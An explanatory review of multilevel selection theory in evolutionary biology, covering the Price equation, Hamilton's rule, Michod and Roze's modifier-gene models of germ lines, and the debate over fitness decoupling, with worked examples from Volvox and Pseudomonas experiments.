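# Formal multilevel models of conflict mediators and fitness decoupling

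## Selection at two levels and the Price equation

In evolutionary biology, a conflict mediator is a trait that limits competition among the members of a group, whether genes in a genome, cells in a body or insects in a colony. Honeybee workers eat the eggs that other workers lay, so nearly all the males in a hive are the queen's sons. Most animals begin life as a single cell, so the cells of the grown body are near-identical copies with little to compete over. Such traits bear on how things that once lived and reproduced alone came to be parts of a bigger organism. The models that address this question belong to multilevel selection theory, which follows natural selection among the members of groups and among the groups at the same time.

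The theory needs only two kinds of group member: cooperators, which give up some of their own fitness to benefit the group, and defectors, which take the benefit without giving up any. In *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, Michod reviews models of early multicellular life in which cooperating cells divide more slowly or die more often than defecting ones. Malignant cancer cells are the best-documented defectors. Within any group, defectors have higher fitness because both kinds receive the benefit but only cooperators give up fitness to provide it. But a group with many cooperators produces more than a group with few. Wilson and Wilson, in an article on the foundations of sociobiology, credit Darwin with seeing this problem first.

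Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, points out that the arithmetic of the Price equation works for any grouping, with or without clear borders, though most groupings have no biological interest. The useful ones are those whose members affect each other's survival and reproduction.

### Two groups of ten

Group A has eight cooperators and two defectors, and group B has two cooperators and eight defectors, so half of the twenty individuals cooperate. Fitness is an individual's average number of offspring, and q is the share of cooperators in a group. Each individual has a baseline fitness of 1 and gains bq from the cooperation in its group, while each cooperator loses c. With b = 2 and c = 0.5, a defector's fitness is 1 + 2q and a cooperator's is 0.5 + 2q.

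| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness of a cooperator | 2.1 | 0.9 | |
| Fitness of a defector | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Offspring of cooperators | 16.8 | 1.8 | 18.6 |
| Offspring of defectors | 5.2 | 11.2 | 16.4 |
| All offspring | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Cooperator share, parents | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Cooperator share, offspring | 0.764 | 0.138 | 0.531 |

The proportion of cooperators falls in both group A and group B but rises overall, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. This happens because group A had half of the parents but produced 22 of the 35 offspring, and most of those 22 are cooperators.

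In this example, a cooperator in group A would gain by defecting. Defecting would lower q to 0.7 and reduce its own benefit by 0.2, but it would save the cost of 0.5. Its fitness would rise from 2.1 to 2.4, while the group's total output would fall from 22 to 20.5.

### Deriving the two-level equation

The Price equation separates the two changes that the table combines. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it in short steps, using only definitions about who descends from whom.

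Give each individual a trait value z, equal to 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. The average of z is then p, the share of cooperators in the whole population. Let w be an individual's fitness and w̄ the average fitness. Each parent contributes to the next generation in proportion to w/w̄. If its offspring differ from it on average by Δz, the new share of cooperators is

p′ = E[w(z + Δz)] / w̄

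where E stands for the average over all parents. Subtract the old share, p = E(z), and multiply through by w̄:

w̄ Δp = E(wz) − w̄ E(z) + E(w Δz)

The first two pieces on the right are the textbook definition of a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. So

w̄ Δp = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance term in the Price equation is the change due to selection. Selection spreads the trait if its bearers have more offspring than average. The other term is the change during transmission, which covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents, including mutation.

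No step in that derivation requires the parents to be individuals, so let them be groups. (The groups here are equal in size; otherwise the averages need weights.) Group j has a cooperator share q_j and an average fitness W_j, and the equation becomes

w̄ Δp = Cov(W_j, q_j) + E(W_j Δq_j)

Now Δq_j is the change inside group j, and the group is itself a small population. The same equation therefore applies within it: W_j Δq_j = Cov_j(w, z) + E_j(w Δz), with the subscript marking a calculation over the members of that group alone. If offspring copy their parents exactly, the last piece is zero. Substituting gives the two-level form:

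w̄ Δp = Cov(W_j, q_j) + E[Cov_j(w, z)]

The first term of the Price equation is between-group selection, the change that comes from some groups outproducing others. The second is within-group selection, the change from some members outproducing others in their own group, averaged over the groups. The equation must keep a third term, for transmission, when mutation keeps turning cooperators into defectors, as it does in a growing body.

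In the example, the average fitness is 1.75. The group averages, 2.2 and 1.3, lie 0.45 above and below it, and the cooperator shares lie 0.3 above and below 0.5. The covariance between group fitness and cooperator share is 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135, and dividing by 1.75 gives a between-group change of about +0.077. Within each group, the covariance is −c q(1 − q) = −0.5 × 0.16 = −0.08, and dividing by 1.75 gives a within-group change of about −0.046. The two changes add up to about +0.031, which raises the cooperator share from 0.50 to 0.531, the same value found by counting offspring.

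The equation must match the count because it is an identity. Critics have stressed this point, and Van Veelen and colleagues likened the equation to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football does need to know this, and that the equation defines selection while leaving prediction to models with more assumptions. In practice, however, the equation alone lacks the information needed to follow a population through several rounds of selection, as Frank (2012) explains in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. In the example, the next generation depends on how the 35 offspring sort themselves into new groups, which the equation does not specify. If offspring always stayed in their parents' groups, defectors would eventually take over both groups. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection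 during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, also deny that the equation's two terms cleanly separate selection on groups from selection on individuals.

### Relatedness and the balance of the two terms

The outcome of selection depends heavily on how much the groups differ in composition. The variance of z over all twenty individuals is p(1 − p) = 0.25, of which 0.09 lies between the groups and 0.16 within them. The between-group share, F_ST, is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36.

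The same number is also relatedness (r), which measures how strongly a trait in one individual predicts the same trait in its group, relative to the population. The average cooperator lives in a group that is 68% cooperators and the average defector in one that is 32% cooperators, so r is the difference, 0.36. Relatedness usually comes from family ties, but its definition is purely statistical. Its value also depends on whether an individual counts as part of its own group. Here, as in Frank's models, the individual is included; excluding it would lower relatedness in the example to about 0.29.

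With r in hand, the two terms collapse into something simpler. Group output rises by b − c for each unit of q, so the between-group covariance is (b − c) times the variance between groups. The within-group covariance is −c times the variance within them. Divide both by the total variance and add:

(b − c)r − c(1 − r) = rb − c

Cooperators increase when rb is greater than c. This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. The example satisfies the rule, since rb is 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 and c is 0.5. If the groups had held seven and three cooperators, with the same costs, benefits and total number of cooperators, r would have been 0.16 and rb only 0.32, and the cooperators' share would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.474.

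Gardner derives the same rule by splitting the same covariance differently, into the effects of an individual's own trait and of its partners' traits on its fitness. Biologists argued for decades over whether kin selection or group selection explained altruism. Gardner argues that the two are alternative descriptions of one process and that the debate was "largely over nothing". That seems right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't settle which description is more useful for a given organism, or which is closer to the causes at work.

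Hamilton's rule gives a direction of change. A small model of Frank's gives a resting point. Let z now be an individual's tendency to compete with its neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1, and z_g the average in its group. The individual takes a share z/z_g of what the group produces, and the group produces 1 − z_g, because effort that goes into competing is lost to production. Fitness is the product:

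w = (z/z_g)(1 − z_g)

More competitiveness always raises an individual's share and lowers the group's total. Frank weights selection between groups by relatedness, r, and selection within groups by 1 − r, and finds that they balance when competitiveness is z* = 1 − r. For example, competitiveness settles at 0.64 when relatedness is 0.36. It ranges from 1 among unrelated members, whose group then produces nothing, to 0 among clones.

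### Where a mediator can act

A conflict mediator is any trait that reduces the opportunity for competition within a group or the gain from it. It changes the costs, the benefits and the make-up of the groups, which have been treated as fixed so far. The gene behind it is usually a modifier gene, which changes the conditions under which selection acts on other genes. Michod's examples for groups of cells include policing of defectors, programmed cell death, a fixed adult size, and a germ line (a set of reproductive cells that the body sets aside early, so that they divide fewer times and have fewer chances to mutate).

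A mediator can act on either term of the two-level equation. It acts on the within-group term if, for example, it halves the advantage of defectors over cooperators in each group, from 0.5 to 0.25, and leaves the groups' outputs at 22 and 13. The within-group change then shrinks from −0.046 to −0.023, and the cooperators' share rises to 0.554 instead of 0.531. A rule for sharing resources could do this. Policing could too, though it usually has a drawback, and Michod assumes that it reduces the group's output.

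The other place is the between-group term. Suppose the founding of new groups sorts the same ten cooperators into nine and one instead of eight and two. The between-group change grows from +0.077 to +0.137, and the cooperators' share reaches 0.611. The within-group change shrinks to −0.026 because the total variance is still 0.25, so any variance that sorting adds between groups must come from within them. In the extreme case, with ten cooperators in one group and ten defectors in the other, the within-group term is zero and the share rises to 0.714. Groups that each grow from one cell come close to this, at least until mutation produces new defectors. Migration between groups reduces the variance between them.

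Both routes require that more productive groups be able to leave more offspring. If each group's patch of ground has room for the same number of young, however many its members could raise, the between-group term is zero. The cooperators' share in the next generation is then the unweighted average of 0.764 and 0.138, or 0.451, and cooperation declines. Under such a cap, sorting members into more distinct groups can slow the loss of cooperators from mixed groups but can never make cooperation spread. Frank notes that, in general, selection within groups dominates where space or resources limit what groups can produce. It also dominates when many rounds of competition occur within groups for each round between them. A trait that shortens the life of the group, or the time over which its members multiply, can therefore act as a mediator without detecting or punishing anyone.

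These calculations show how a mediator helps cooperators once it is in place, but they don't explain why it would evolve. The mediator's own gene still has to spread, and some individuals have to lose fitness to support it.

### Two ways to count a group's success

In the example, a group's fitness was the average output of its members, which was 2.2 for group A and 1.3 for group B. Group fitness can also be measured by counting the new groups that a group leaves. If a group splits in two whenever it reaches twenty members, group A leaves two groups and group B remains one. If a third group's members multiplied quickly but the group never split, it would have high fitness by the first measure but leave no offspring groups.

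Damuth and Heisler named these two approaches in 1988. Multilevel selection 1 (MLS1) focuses on individuals and treats the group as the setting that affects their fitness. Multilevel selection 2 (MLS2) focuses on groups, which survive and reproduce as groups. Biologists measure an oak tree's fitness by counting its seedlings, rather than by averaging the division rates of its cells. For a loose cluster of algae, the average reproductive output of the cells may be all there is to measure. MLS2 also requires more of the groups, since selection among them has a lasting effect only if offspring groups resemble their parents.

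Michod describes the change from a group of cells to an organism as a shift from MLS1 to MLS2, driven by conflict mediators. Not everyone accepts that these are two separate processes. *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, a 2023 reappraisal, starts from the MLS2 version of the equation and argues that, under certain assumptions, it already contains the MLS1 version. If so, MLS1 and MLS2 are two ways of describing the same process, and a shift from one to the other can't by itself explain how organisms arose.

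### From Price to the major transitions

George Price took up evolutionary theory at the Galton Laboratory in London after working as a chemist on the Manhattan Project, a science journalist and a computer developer at IBM. The first version of the equation appeared in a short paper in *Nature* (Price, 1970) and dealt with changes in gene frequency. Price suggested that readers picture a line through a plot of fitness against gene frequency whenever they wondered why deer shed their antlers or dolphins play. A second paper in 1972 extended the equation to groups, in a presentation Frank calls rather cryptic.

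The Price equation did not catch on quickly. By 1973 Price was disappointed with it, according to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, and complained to Hamilton that it did not distinguish selection pressures from properties of the population. Hamilton, who had helped get the first paper published, kept using the equation. In 1975, the year Price died, Hamilton published the paper that turned the two-level form into a working theory of group selection. Few students took to the equation, and by the end of the decade Hamilton wondered whether it appealed to him and Price because of a mental quirk that only they shared.

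The idea of a mediator has separate origins. John Maynard Smith distinguished kin selection from group selection in 1964, when many biologists still explained traits by the good of the species. In 1971 Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament, in which the majority unites against any gene that profits at the others' expense. Leo Buss applied similar reasoning to bodies in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987), arguing that features of animal development evolved to restrain competition among cell lineages. In 1995 Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry extended the question to the whole series of major transitions, from the first chromosomes to insect societies, asking in each case why selection among the parts had not wrecked the whole. Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, counts Buss's book, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's, and a 1999 book by Michod as the field's pioneering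 works. Michod joined the two lines of work, much of it with Denis Roze, by combining a Price equation for cells and bodies with a second gene for the mediator, which could spread or disappear.

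## Modifier genes in models of the first multicellular organisms

Michod and Roze's 1997 model follows two genes through the life cycle of a simple multicellular organism. The first gene has two versions, C, which makes a cell cooperate, and D, which makes it defect. The usual version of the second gene leaves the group's development unchanged, while a rare version, M, alters it, for instance by creating a germ line. The model gives the conditions under which M spreads.

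### From one cell to an adult group

Each group starts as one cell, which divides for *t* rounds. At every division, a small fraction *μ* of the cooperators' daughter cells mutate into defectors. Michod ignores mutation in the other direction, since there are many more ways to lose a complex trait than to gain one. Defectors divide faster, with *a* divisions for every division of a cooperator. When growth stops, the group releases single cells, and each of these founds a new group. In some versions the released cells first fuse with cells from other groups and exchange genes, but the simplest version is asexual.

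The formulas for the adult group appear in Michod, Nedelcu and Roze (2003), *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality*. A cooperating founder leaves

cooperators: 2^t (1 − μ)^t

defectors: μ [2^(at) − 2^t (1 − μ)^t] / (2^(a−1) − 1 + μ)

The first line is t doublings, each of which loses a fraction μ to mutation. The second line adds up the descendants of every mutant. A defecting founder leaves 2^(at) defectors and no cooperators. A group of n cells, of which a share q cooperate, then produces offspring in proportion to

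W = n(1 + bq)

where b is the benefit of cooperating. Output therefore rises with the group's size as well as with its level of cooperation.

Michod's worked example has a mutation rate of 0.003, a benefit of 30, a development time of 40 and a defector division rate of 1.1. M creates a germ line that divides for only 5 rounds, 35 fewer than the rest of the body. The formulas then give the following figures, with cell numbers and output in trillions.

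| | Cooperating founder, no germ line | Cooperating founder, germ line | Defecting founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the adult group | 1.64 | 1.64 | 17.59 |
| Cooperator share of the adult group | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0 |
| Group output | 30.89 | 30.89 | 17.59 |
| Cooperator share of the offspring | 0.594 | 0.983 | 0 |
| Offspring of the founder's own type | 18.35 | 30.36 | 17.59 |

With a mutation rate of 0.3% per division, 41% of a cooperator's descendants are defectors by the end of development. The benefit of cooperation, set at 30, has to be large because a group of pure defectors grows to more than ten times the size of a cooperative one. Michod acknowledges that fast-dividing cells would do well in this model even if cells in a group had no effect on one another.

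The mutation rate is also open to question, because the model takes a whole-genome rate from microbes and applies it to one gene. Michod and colleagues call this "clearly a leap".

### Four equilibria

The population can come to rest in four states.

| | First gene | Second gene | Michod's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D only | No M | Single cells, no organism |
| 2 | D only | M only | Never stable, of no biological interest |
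| 3 | C and D | No M | A proto-organism: cooperating cells without group-level functions |
| 4 | C and D | M only | An individual organism, with functions that limit conflict inside it |

In this model, an organism originates when the population moves from the third equilibrium to the fourth. C and D coexist at both equilibria because mutation keeps producing defectors while selection among groups removes them.

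In the worked example, Michod reports that cooperation rises from nearly zero to more than 0.90 during this move. Both figures follow from the last row of the first table. Without M, each cooperating founder leaves 18.35 cooperating offspring and each defecting founder leaves 17.59 defecting ones, so cooperation barely survives. At equilibrium the cooperators' share is constant, so the average output of all groups must equal 18.35, which requires about 6% of founding cells to be cooperators. Once every cell carries M, the average must be 30.36, which requires 96%.

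In the asexual model, the germ line raises the heritability of group fitness from 0.594 to 0.983. Heritability here is the slope of a line that predicts the fitness of offspring groups from the fitness of their parent groups. Defecting founders always breed true, so in this model the slope equals the share of cooperators among a cooperative group's offspring. Michod also reports that the change within cooperative groups drops from about 0.4 to near zero, but this is the same result, since that change is one minus the same share.

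The size of the jump depends heavily on the defectors' division rate. If that rate were 1.05 instead of 1.1, cooperators would make up 75% of founding cells before M appeared, and M would raise their share to 98%. At 1.11, there would be no cooperators left for M to help. The example therefore starts very close to the point where cooperation collapses, which makes the effect of the germ line look as large as possible.

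### How the modifier spreads

M changes the make-up of the offspring without giving an advantage to the cell that carries it or raising the output of the group. A cooperating founder with M leaves more cooperating offspring than one without, and those offspring carry M too. At the third equilibrium, C must be fitter than D on average to offset its losses to mutation. M spreads because it tends to be inherited along with C, a process geneticists call hitchhiking.

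When reproduction is asexual, the modifier M spreads if it raises the product of a cooperative group's output and the share of its offspring that cooperate. Here M raises that product from 18.35 to 30.36, so it increases by about 65% per generation while it is rare.

The Price equation describes the same transition at the level of the population. Here a group's trait value is its founder's type, and the within-group term includes both mutation and the faster division of defectors. At the third equilibrium, the between-group and within-group terms are +0.039 and −0.039, which cancel as they must at equilibrium. Midway through the transition, when half of all founding cells cooperate and nearly all of the cooperators carry M, the terms are about +0.137 and −0.011, and cooperation is rising fast. At the fourth equilibrium they cancel again, at +0.017 and −0.017. A biologist who measured only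 the two equilibria could not detect the transition from the balance of the terms alone.

### When the modifier fails

A modifier can fail because it lowers the group's fitness too much. Michod describes the germ line in the example as costly, but the formula subtracts only the 32 germ cells from a body of more than a trillion. Michod and colleagues later considered a more demanding assumption, in which the group also loses all the body cells that the germ cells' ancestor would have produced. Setting a cell aside at the first division then reduces the body by about half. A cooperating founder with M would leave only about 15 cooperating offspring, compared with 18.35 without it, and the germ line would not evolve. Under this assumption, the best time to set cells aside is partway through development, late enough to save most of the body and early enough to avoid many mutations.

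Recombination is another obstacle, because it separates M from C. The 2003 calculations leave it out. If sex reshuffled the two genes freely in every generation of the worked example, M would still spread, but by about 5% per generation instead of 65%. Most founding cells at the third equilibrium are defectors, so reshuffling mostly moves M into groups with no cooperation to preserve. In an asexual population, a modifier could spread even if it reduced group output by almost 40%, but with free recombination it could spread only if the reduction were below about 5%.

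M also fails if there is no cooperation to protect. When defectors divide at a rate of 1.11, a population in which all cells had the germ line could maintain cooperation, but it couldn't arise by these steps because cooperation would disappear before M appeared. A conflict mediator of this kind can preserve and extend cooperation but can't start it.

### Policing, cell death, fixed size and the bottleneck

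Michod and Nedelcu (2003) explain in *On the Reorganization of Fitness During Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* that the other modifiers change different parts of the same model. Policing reduces the benefit of cooperation because it takes cooperators' time and energy. In the worked example, policing that halved the defectors' advantage, from 1.1 to 1.05, would spread as long as the benefit stayed above about 23, which means it could use up almost a quarter of the benefit.

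Even if policing removed the defectors' entire advantage, mutation over 40 rounds would still turn 11% of a cooperator's descendants into defectors, compared with 1.7% in a germ line that divides 5 times. Programmed cell death can do better than such policing because the modifier can directly lower the survival and division rate of mutant cells below that of cooperators. A fixed adult size limits the growth during which defectors increase relative to cooperators.

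The single-cell bottleneck increases the differences between groups. If the adult group in the example, with 59% cooperators, released clumps of ten random cells instead of single cells, fewer than 1% of the clumps would be free of defectors, and the variance in their composition would be a tenth of what it is with single cells. Defectors would nearly always have cooperators to exploit, whereas a defector that founds a group alone has none.

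Some of these traits can evolve even when cheating doesn't benefit the cell. Michod and Nedelcu point out in *Cooperation and conflict during the unicellular–multicellular and prokaryotic–eukaryotic transitions* that a cell may benefit from its own cooperation, so a mutation that destroys cooperation harms both cell and group. Modifiers still evolve if the group suffers more than the cell. A germ line is therefore weak evidence that the cells of an organism's ancestors were in conflict.

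### A test on *Volvox*

Michod and colleagues applied the model to *Volvox carteri*, a green alga that forms a swimming ball of about 4,000 cells. Sixteen are large germ cells, and the rest are small body cells that propel the ball and never divide again. The alga sets aside the 16 germ cells separately, after the ninth round of division. It could instead have set aside one cell after the fifth round and let it divide four more times. Both routes produce 16 germ cells after nine divisions and 3,968 body cells after twelve.

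The model predicts that the route with one ancestral germ cell should evolve more easily, but *Volvox* uses the other route. Michod and colleagues argue that this is because the cells of a *Volvox* embryo don't grow between divisions, and any cell that ends up smaller than about 8 micrometres becomes a body cell. Germ cells that divided equally nine times would be too small. Unequal divisions keep 16 cells above the limit while producing many small ones. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the biology of the alga and not from the model, which failed the only test specific enough to show that it was wrong.

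*Volvox* supplies good examples of the model's defectors. In some mutants, body cells grow, lose their flagella and turn into germ cells, and the colony can no longer swim properly. These mutants arise fairly often but have no established populations in nature. In the laboratory, where a colony doesn't need to swim towards light, they have higher fitness than ordinary *Volvox*. The model treats the benefit of cooperation as a constant, but in *Volvox* it depends on the colony's environment.

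### The charge of circularity

Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr object that the model is meant to explain how groups came to reproduce, but assumes that the "capacity to leave group offspring is already in place". They propose instead that the first reproductive cells were defectors that left the group. Ellen Clarke similarly argues that traits such as germ lines, policing and bottlenecks help define an organism, so an explanation that includes them from the start assumes what it is meant to explain.

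Michod replies that M is absent at the third equilibrium. The second gene is present there, but its usual version has no effect. Groups differ in output at that stage only because some contain more cooperators, which Michod doesn't count as a new level of reproduction. The new level appears when M changes development so that offspring groups reliably resemble their parents.

The reply works for the germ line, which arises in the course of the model, but less well for the life cycle. In the worked example, every group grows from one cell and releases single cells from the first generation on. The bottleneck, one of the traits on Clarke's list, is therefore present from the start, and it is why heritability starts at about 0.6 rather than near zero. Michod and Roze did study the number of founding cells as an evolving trait, but those models also assume a regular cycle in which adults produce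 founders and founders grow into adults. So Rainey and Kerr are right that the origin of the cycle needs a separate explanation.

Michod answers that the rival account from Rainey's group has the same starting point, since it begins with cells already distributed among patches that differ in output. Some initial heritability may also arise without earlier selection for it, as Zamani-Dahaj, Burnetti and colleagues (2023) argued in *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* using mathematical models, engineered organisms and simulations.

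### Evidence from living organisms

Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that conflict played no part in the origin of multicellularity. He reasons that the first groups were small clones whose cells had divided only a few times, so harmful mutations would have been very rare. Michod's formulas support this argument. His worked example describes a body of more than a trillion cells, far larger than the first multicellular organisms would have been. With the same mutation and division rates, a group that stopped after 5 rounds of cell division, at about 32 cells, would contain only 1.7% defectors. Cooperators would make up about 98% of founding cells without any modifier, so a germ line could improve very little.

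The model therefore better explains how small organisms became large ones. Bourke thinks conflict did matter at that stage, because each added round of division gives mutants more time to arise and multiply. Jacobus Boomsma, whose 2022 book Bourke reviews, also finds no conflict at the origin and treats later changes as elaboration. Bourke replies that an organism can still fail after its origin, as cancer shows, and that the lineages conflict destroyed no longer exist to be counted.

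Many organisms without mediators are not small, simple or unhealthy, which is evidence against the view that large and complex bodies need mediators. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) collects examples from across the animal kingdom. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, usually reproduces by budding off a many-celled copy of itself, and its adult stem cells can produce both body and germ cells. Sponges and many flatworms have similar stem cells. One asexual strain of flatworm, kept in laboratories for decades, reproduces only by splitting in two, yet it seems to function as well as sexual strains.

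Open conflict between the cells of such animals appears to be rare, though few researchers have looked for it. The clearest case is *Botryllus*, a sea squirt whose colonies can fuse. After fusion, some strains contribute cells only to the gonads of the shared body. Fusion brings together cells from different founders, so this conflict comes from low relatedness rather than mutation within a clone.

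The widest test so far is Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, which compares 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Organisms that set aside a germ line early have more cell types for their size, but not more cells. Organisms that pass through a single cell in every generation have neither more cells nor more cell types than those that can also bud or split. Early germ lines and single-cell stages in every generation tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.74.

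The bottleneck result is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears, because Howe and colleagues counted a species as lacking a strict bottleneck if there was any record of it budding or splitting. This puts *Hydra*, which sometimes reproduces sexually, in the same class as an animal that never passes through a single-cell stage. An occasional bottleneck may be enough to remove defectors. Nobody has good data on how often most species have one, so the models' predictions about the number of founding cells can't be tested properly.

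The germ-line result is weaker than it looks because it disappears when animals are left out. In the data, an early germ line seems to have evolved only once in animals and once in the group of algae that includes *Volvox*, and the algae did not evolve many cell types afterward. Animals are therefore the only clear case of an early germ line followed by many cell types, and they differ from plants and fungi in many other ways.

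Even in animals, the early germ line may have succeeded for reasons other than conflict. For example, it could free the remaining cells to specialise, since they would no longer need to be able to produce a whole new organism. Two models from 2016 give other reasons that do not depend on defectors. In *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline*, an early germ line evolves when cells make many errors in copying the DNA of their mitochondria, the structures that supply their energy. In *Epigenetic inheritance systems contribute to the evolution of a germline*, cells lose useful chemical marks on their DNA as they specialise, and lineages do better if only the cells that keep the marks reproduce.

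Howe and colleagues suggest how to tell some of these explanations apart. If the early germ line mattered because it kept out harmful mutations, species that form germ cells late should carry more of these mutations. If it mattered because it freed other cells to specialise, the genes that control early development should have evolved more slowly in species that form germ cells late.

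## Whether fitness at two levels can decouple

In Michod's worked example, average group output rises from 18.35 to 30.36 as the germ line spreads, because groups founded by cooperators replace groups founded by defectors. The average adult group shrinks from about 16.7 trillion cells to about 2.3 trillion, because cooperators divide more slowly. By these two figures, the transition raises the fitness of groups and lowers the fitness of cells. Michod calls this fitness decoupling, and many biologists have taken it as a sign that a group is becoming an organism. Critics reply that the two figures measure different things.

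### From transfer to counterfactual fitness

In the late 1990s, Michod described evolutionary transitions in individuality as a transfer of fitness. Altruism lowers a cell's fitness and benefits its group, so its spread seems to move fitness from cells to groups. In 2003 Michod and Nedelcu wrote that group fitness "becomes decoupled from the fitness of its lower-level components" as a transition proceeds. In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) trace the idea forward to Okasha's 2006 book on the levels of selection, which divides a transition into three stages. Group fitness is at first the average fitness of the members, then proportional to that average, and finally no longer proportional to it.

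When Shelton and Michod say that the fitness of specialised cells falls to zero, they mean counterfactual fitness, the fitness a cell would have if it lived alone with the same traits. They don't mean the fitness that cells have inside a healthy body, where they survive and divide. A specialised germ cell survives poorly on its own and a specialised body cell can't reproduce, yet together they can make a successful colony. Shelton and Michod concede that a 2005 article of Michod's made the two kinds of fitness easy to confuse by not saying "would have".

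In a model of early algal colonies, cell and colony fitness decouple only in a counterfactual sense. Each cell divides its effort between growth and survival, and larger colonies protect their cells better. All the cells in a colony are alike, so colony fitness and cell fitness are equal by definition. Selection still moves the cells away from the division of effort that would suit a solitary life, which lowers their counterfactual fitness, the fitness they would have if they lived alone.

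### An experiment with bacterial mats

The best-known evidence for decoupling comes from *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that needs oxygen. In an unshaken vial of broth, some mutants overproduce a glue that holds their daughter cells together in a mat at the surface, where oxygen is available. These mutants are cooperators, and making the glue slows their growth. Smooth mutants, which have stopped making it, are defectors that multiply inside the mat until it collapses.

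In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) put such mats through two life cycles. In one, after a mat had grown for six days, the researchers moved only its smooth cells to fresh broth, where the cells had three days to produce new mat-forming mutants. A single mat-forming colony founded the next generation. The smooth cells, which are defectors, therefore served as reproductive cells, as Rainey and Kerr had proposed. In the other, the researchers moved only mat-forming cells.

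In a first trial of the defector cycle, all 120 lines died out by the sixth generation, mostly because they produced no smooth cells in time. For the main experiment, the researchers arranged 120 lines per life cycle in 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line died out, a randomly chosen survivor from the same population replaced it, which created selection between lines. After ten generations, they measured a line's fitness by the number of new mats it left in competition with a marked strain. They measured cell fitness by the number of cells in the mats after the first six days.

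| Change over ten generations | Smooth cells carry the line forward | Mat-forming cells carry the line forward |
|---|---|---|
| Line fitness | Rose (P = 0.039) | Rose (P < 0.0001) |
| Cell fitness | Fell (P = 0.003) | Rose (P = 0.036) |
| Production of smooth cells | Earlier and more reliable | Later and in fewer lines |

Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that fitness had decoupled in the first life cycle, where lines did better although their mats held fewer cells. The most successful line had evolved a genetic switch. A mutation in a DNA repair gene made copying errors common in runs of the DNA letter G, including a run in a gene that controls the glue, and gaining or losing a single G there turned glue production on or off. When the researchers restored the repair gene, the line switched between the two cell types more slowly and less reliably.

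The switch is convincing evidence of selection between lines, but the evidence for decoupling is much weaker. The cell count stops after six days, so it doesn't show whether any of those cells had descendants in the next mat. A crowded mat with no smooth cells would have high cell fitness by this measure but leave no descendant mats or cells. Hammerschmidt, Rose and Rainey, three of the four scientists who ran the study, later joined Bourrat in rejecting its interpretation.

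In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), from Rainey's group, took the line with the switch and a copy with the switch disabled through ten more life cycles. They judged the usual competition test inadequate, partly because it covers too short a time, so they instead recorded how often lines avoided extinction over a full cycle. Lines with the switch died out less often. In wider vials, where mats collapse more easily, lines without the switch nearly went extinct before they evolved a new one based on a different repair gene.

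### Why group and cell fitness must be equal

Bourrat and colleagues prove that group fitness equals cell fitness when both cover the same events over the same time. Their model sorts groups by size. In each time step, some groups of each size grow, some shrink and some die, and groups leave single-celled offspring. If these rates stay constant, the mix of sizes settles down, and the population then multiplies by the same number, λ, in every step. Group fitness, F, is the long-run growth rate of the number of groups, which is ln λ. Cell fitness has three possible measures:

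- f1 is the growth rate of cells inside a group, ignoring the birth and death of whole groups.
- f2 is the growth rate of cells that cannot form groups, which corresponds to counterfactual fitness.
- f3 is the growth rate of all cells in all groups, over the whole life cycle.

A population of only single cells and pairs is enough to illustrate the argument. In this table, the ancestral type puts more into growth and offspring, while the derived type puts more into keeping pairs alive. The last four rows show the factor by which each count multiplies per step. F and the three cell measures are the logarithms of these factors.

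| Per time step | Ancestral type | Derived type |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells that survive as single cells | 20% | 30% |
| Single cells that grow into pairs | 30% | 20% |
| Pairs that survive | 30% | 90% |
| Single-celled offspring per cell | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Cells inside a group (f1) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Cells that live alone (f2) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| All cells (f3) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| All groups (F) | 1.2 | 1.3 |

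The ancestral population settles at three single cells for every pair. Suppose it has 300 single cells and 100 pairs, which makes 400 groups and 500 cells. One step later it has 360 single cells and 120 pairs, or 480 groups and 600 cells, so the numbers of groups and cells have both grown by a fifth. They have to grow at the same rate because a stable mix of sizes fixes the average number of cells per group, here at 1.25.

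Cell fitness and group fitness can differ until the proportions of single cells and pairs settle. In a population that starts with 400 single cells and no pairs, the number of groups would grow by 10% in the first step and the number of cells by 40%. The difference disappears in the long run unless groups can keep growing forever, which Bourrat and colleagues consider unrealistic.

The derived type outcompetes the ancestral one because both F and f3 rise from 1.2 to 1.3. But f2 falls from 1.1 to 1.0, because a cell on its own has fewer offspring and no pair to keep alive. Decoupling appears only when F is compared with f1 or f2.

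Bourrat and colleagues get the same pattern from a model with 30 group sizes, in which one trait divides effort between survival and growth. Single cells have a 10% chance of surviving each step, however much they invest in survival. A solitary cell therefore does best by investing nothing in survival, and any investment lowers f2. The model shows how a trade-off can produce the appearance of decoupling, but because the fall in f2 is built into the model, it can't show how common the pattern is in nature.

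The equality is even simpler in Michod's worked example. Every group starts as one cell and releases single cells, so each founding cell produces as many new founding cells as its group produces new groups. The fall from 16.7 to 2.3 trillion cells is a change in something like f1, measured before the groups reproduce.

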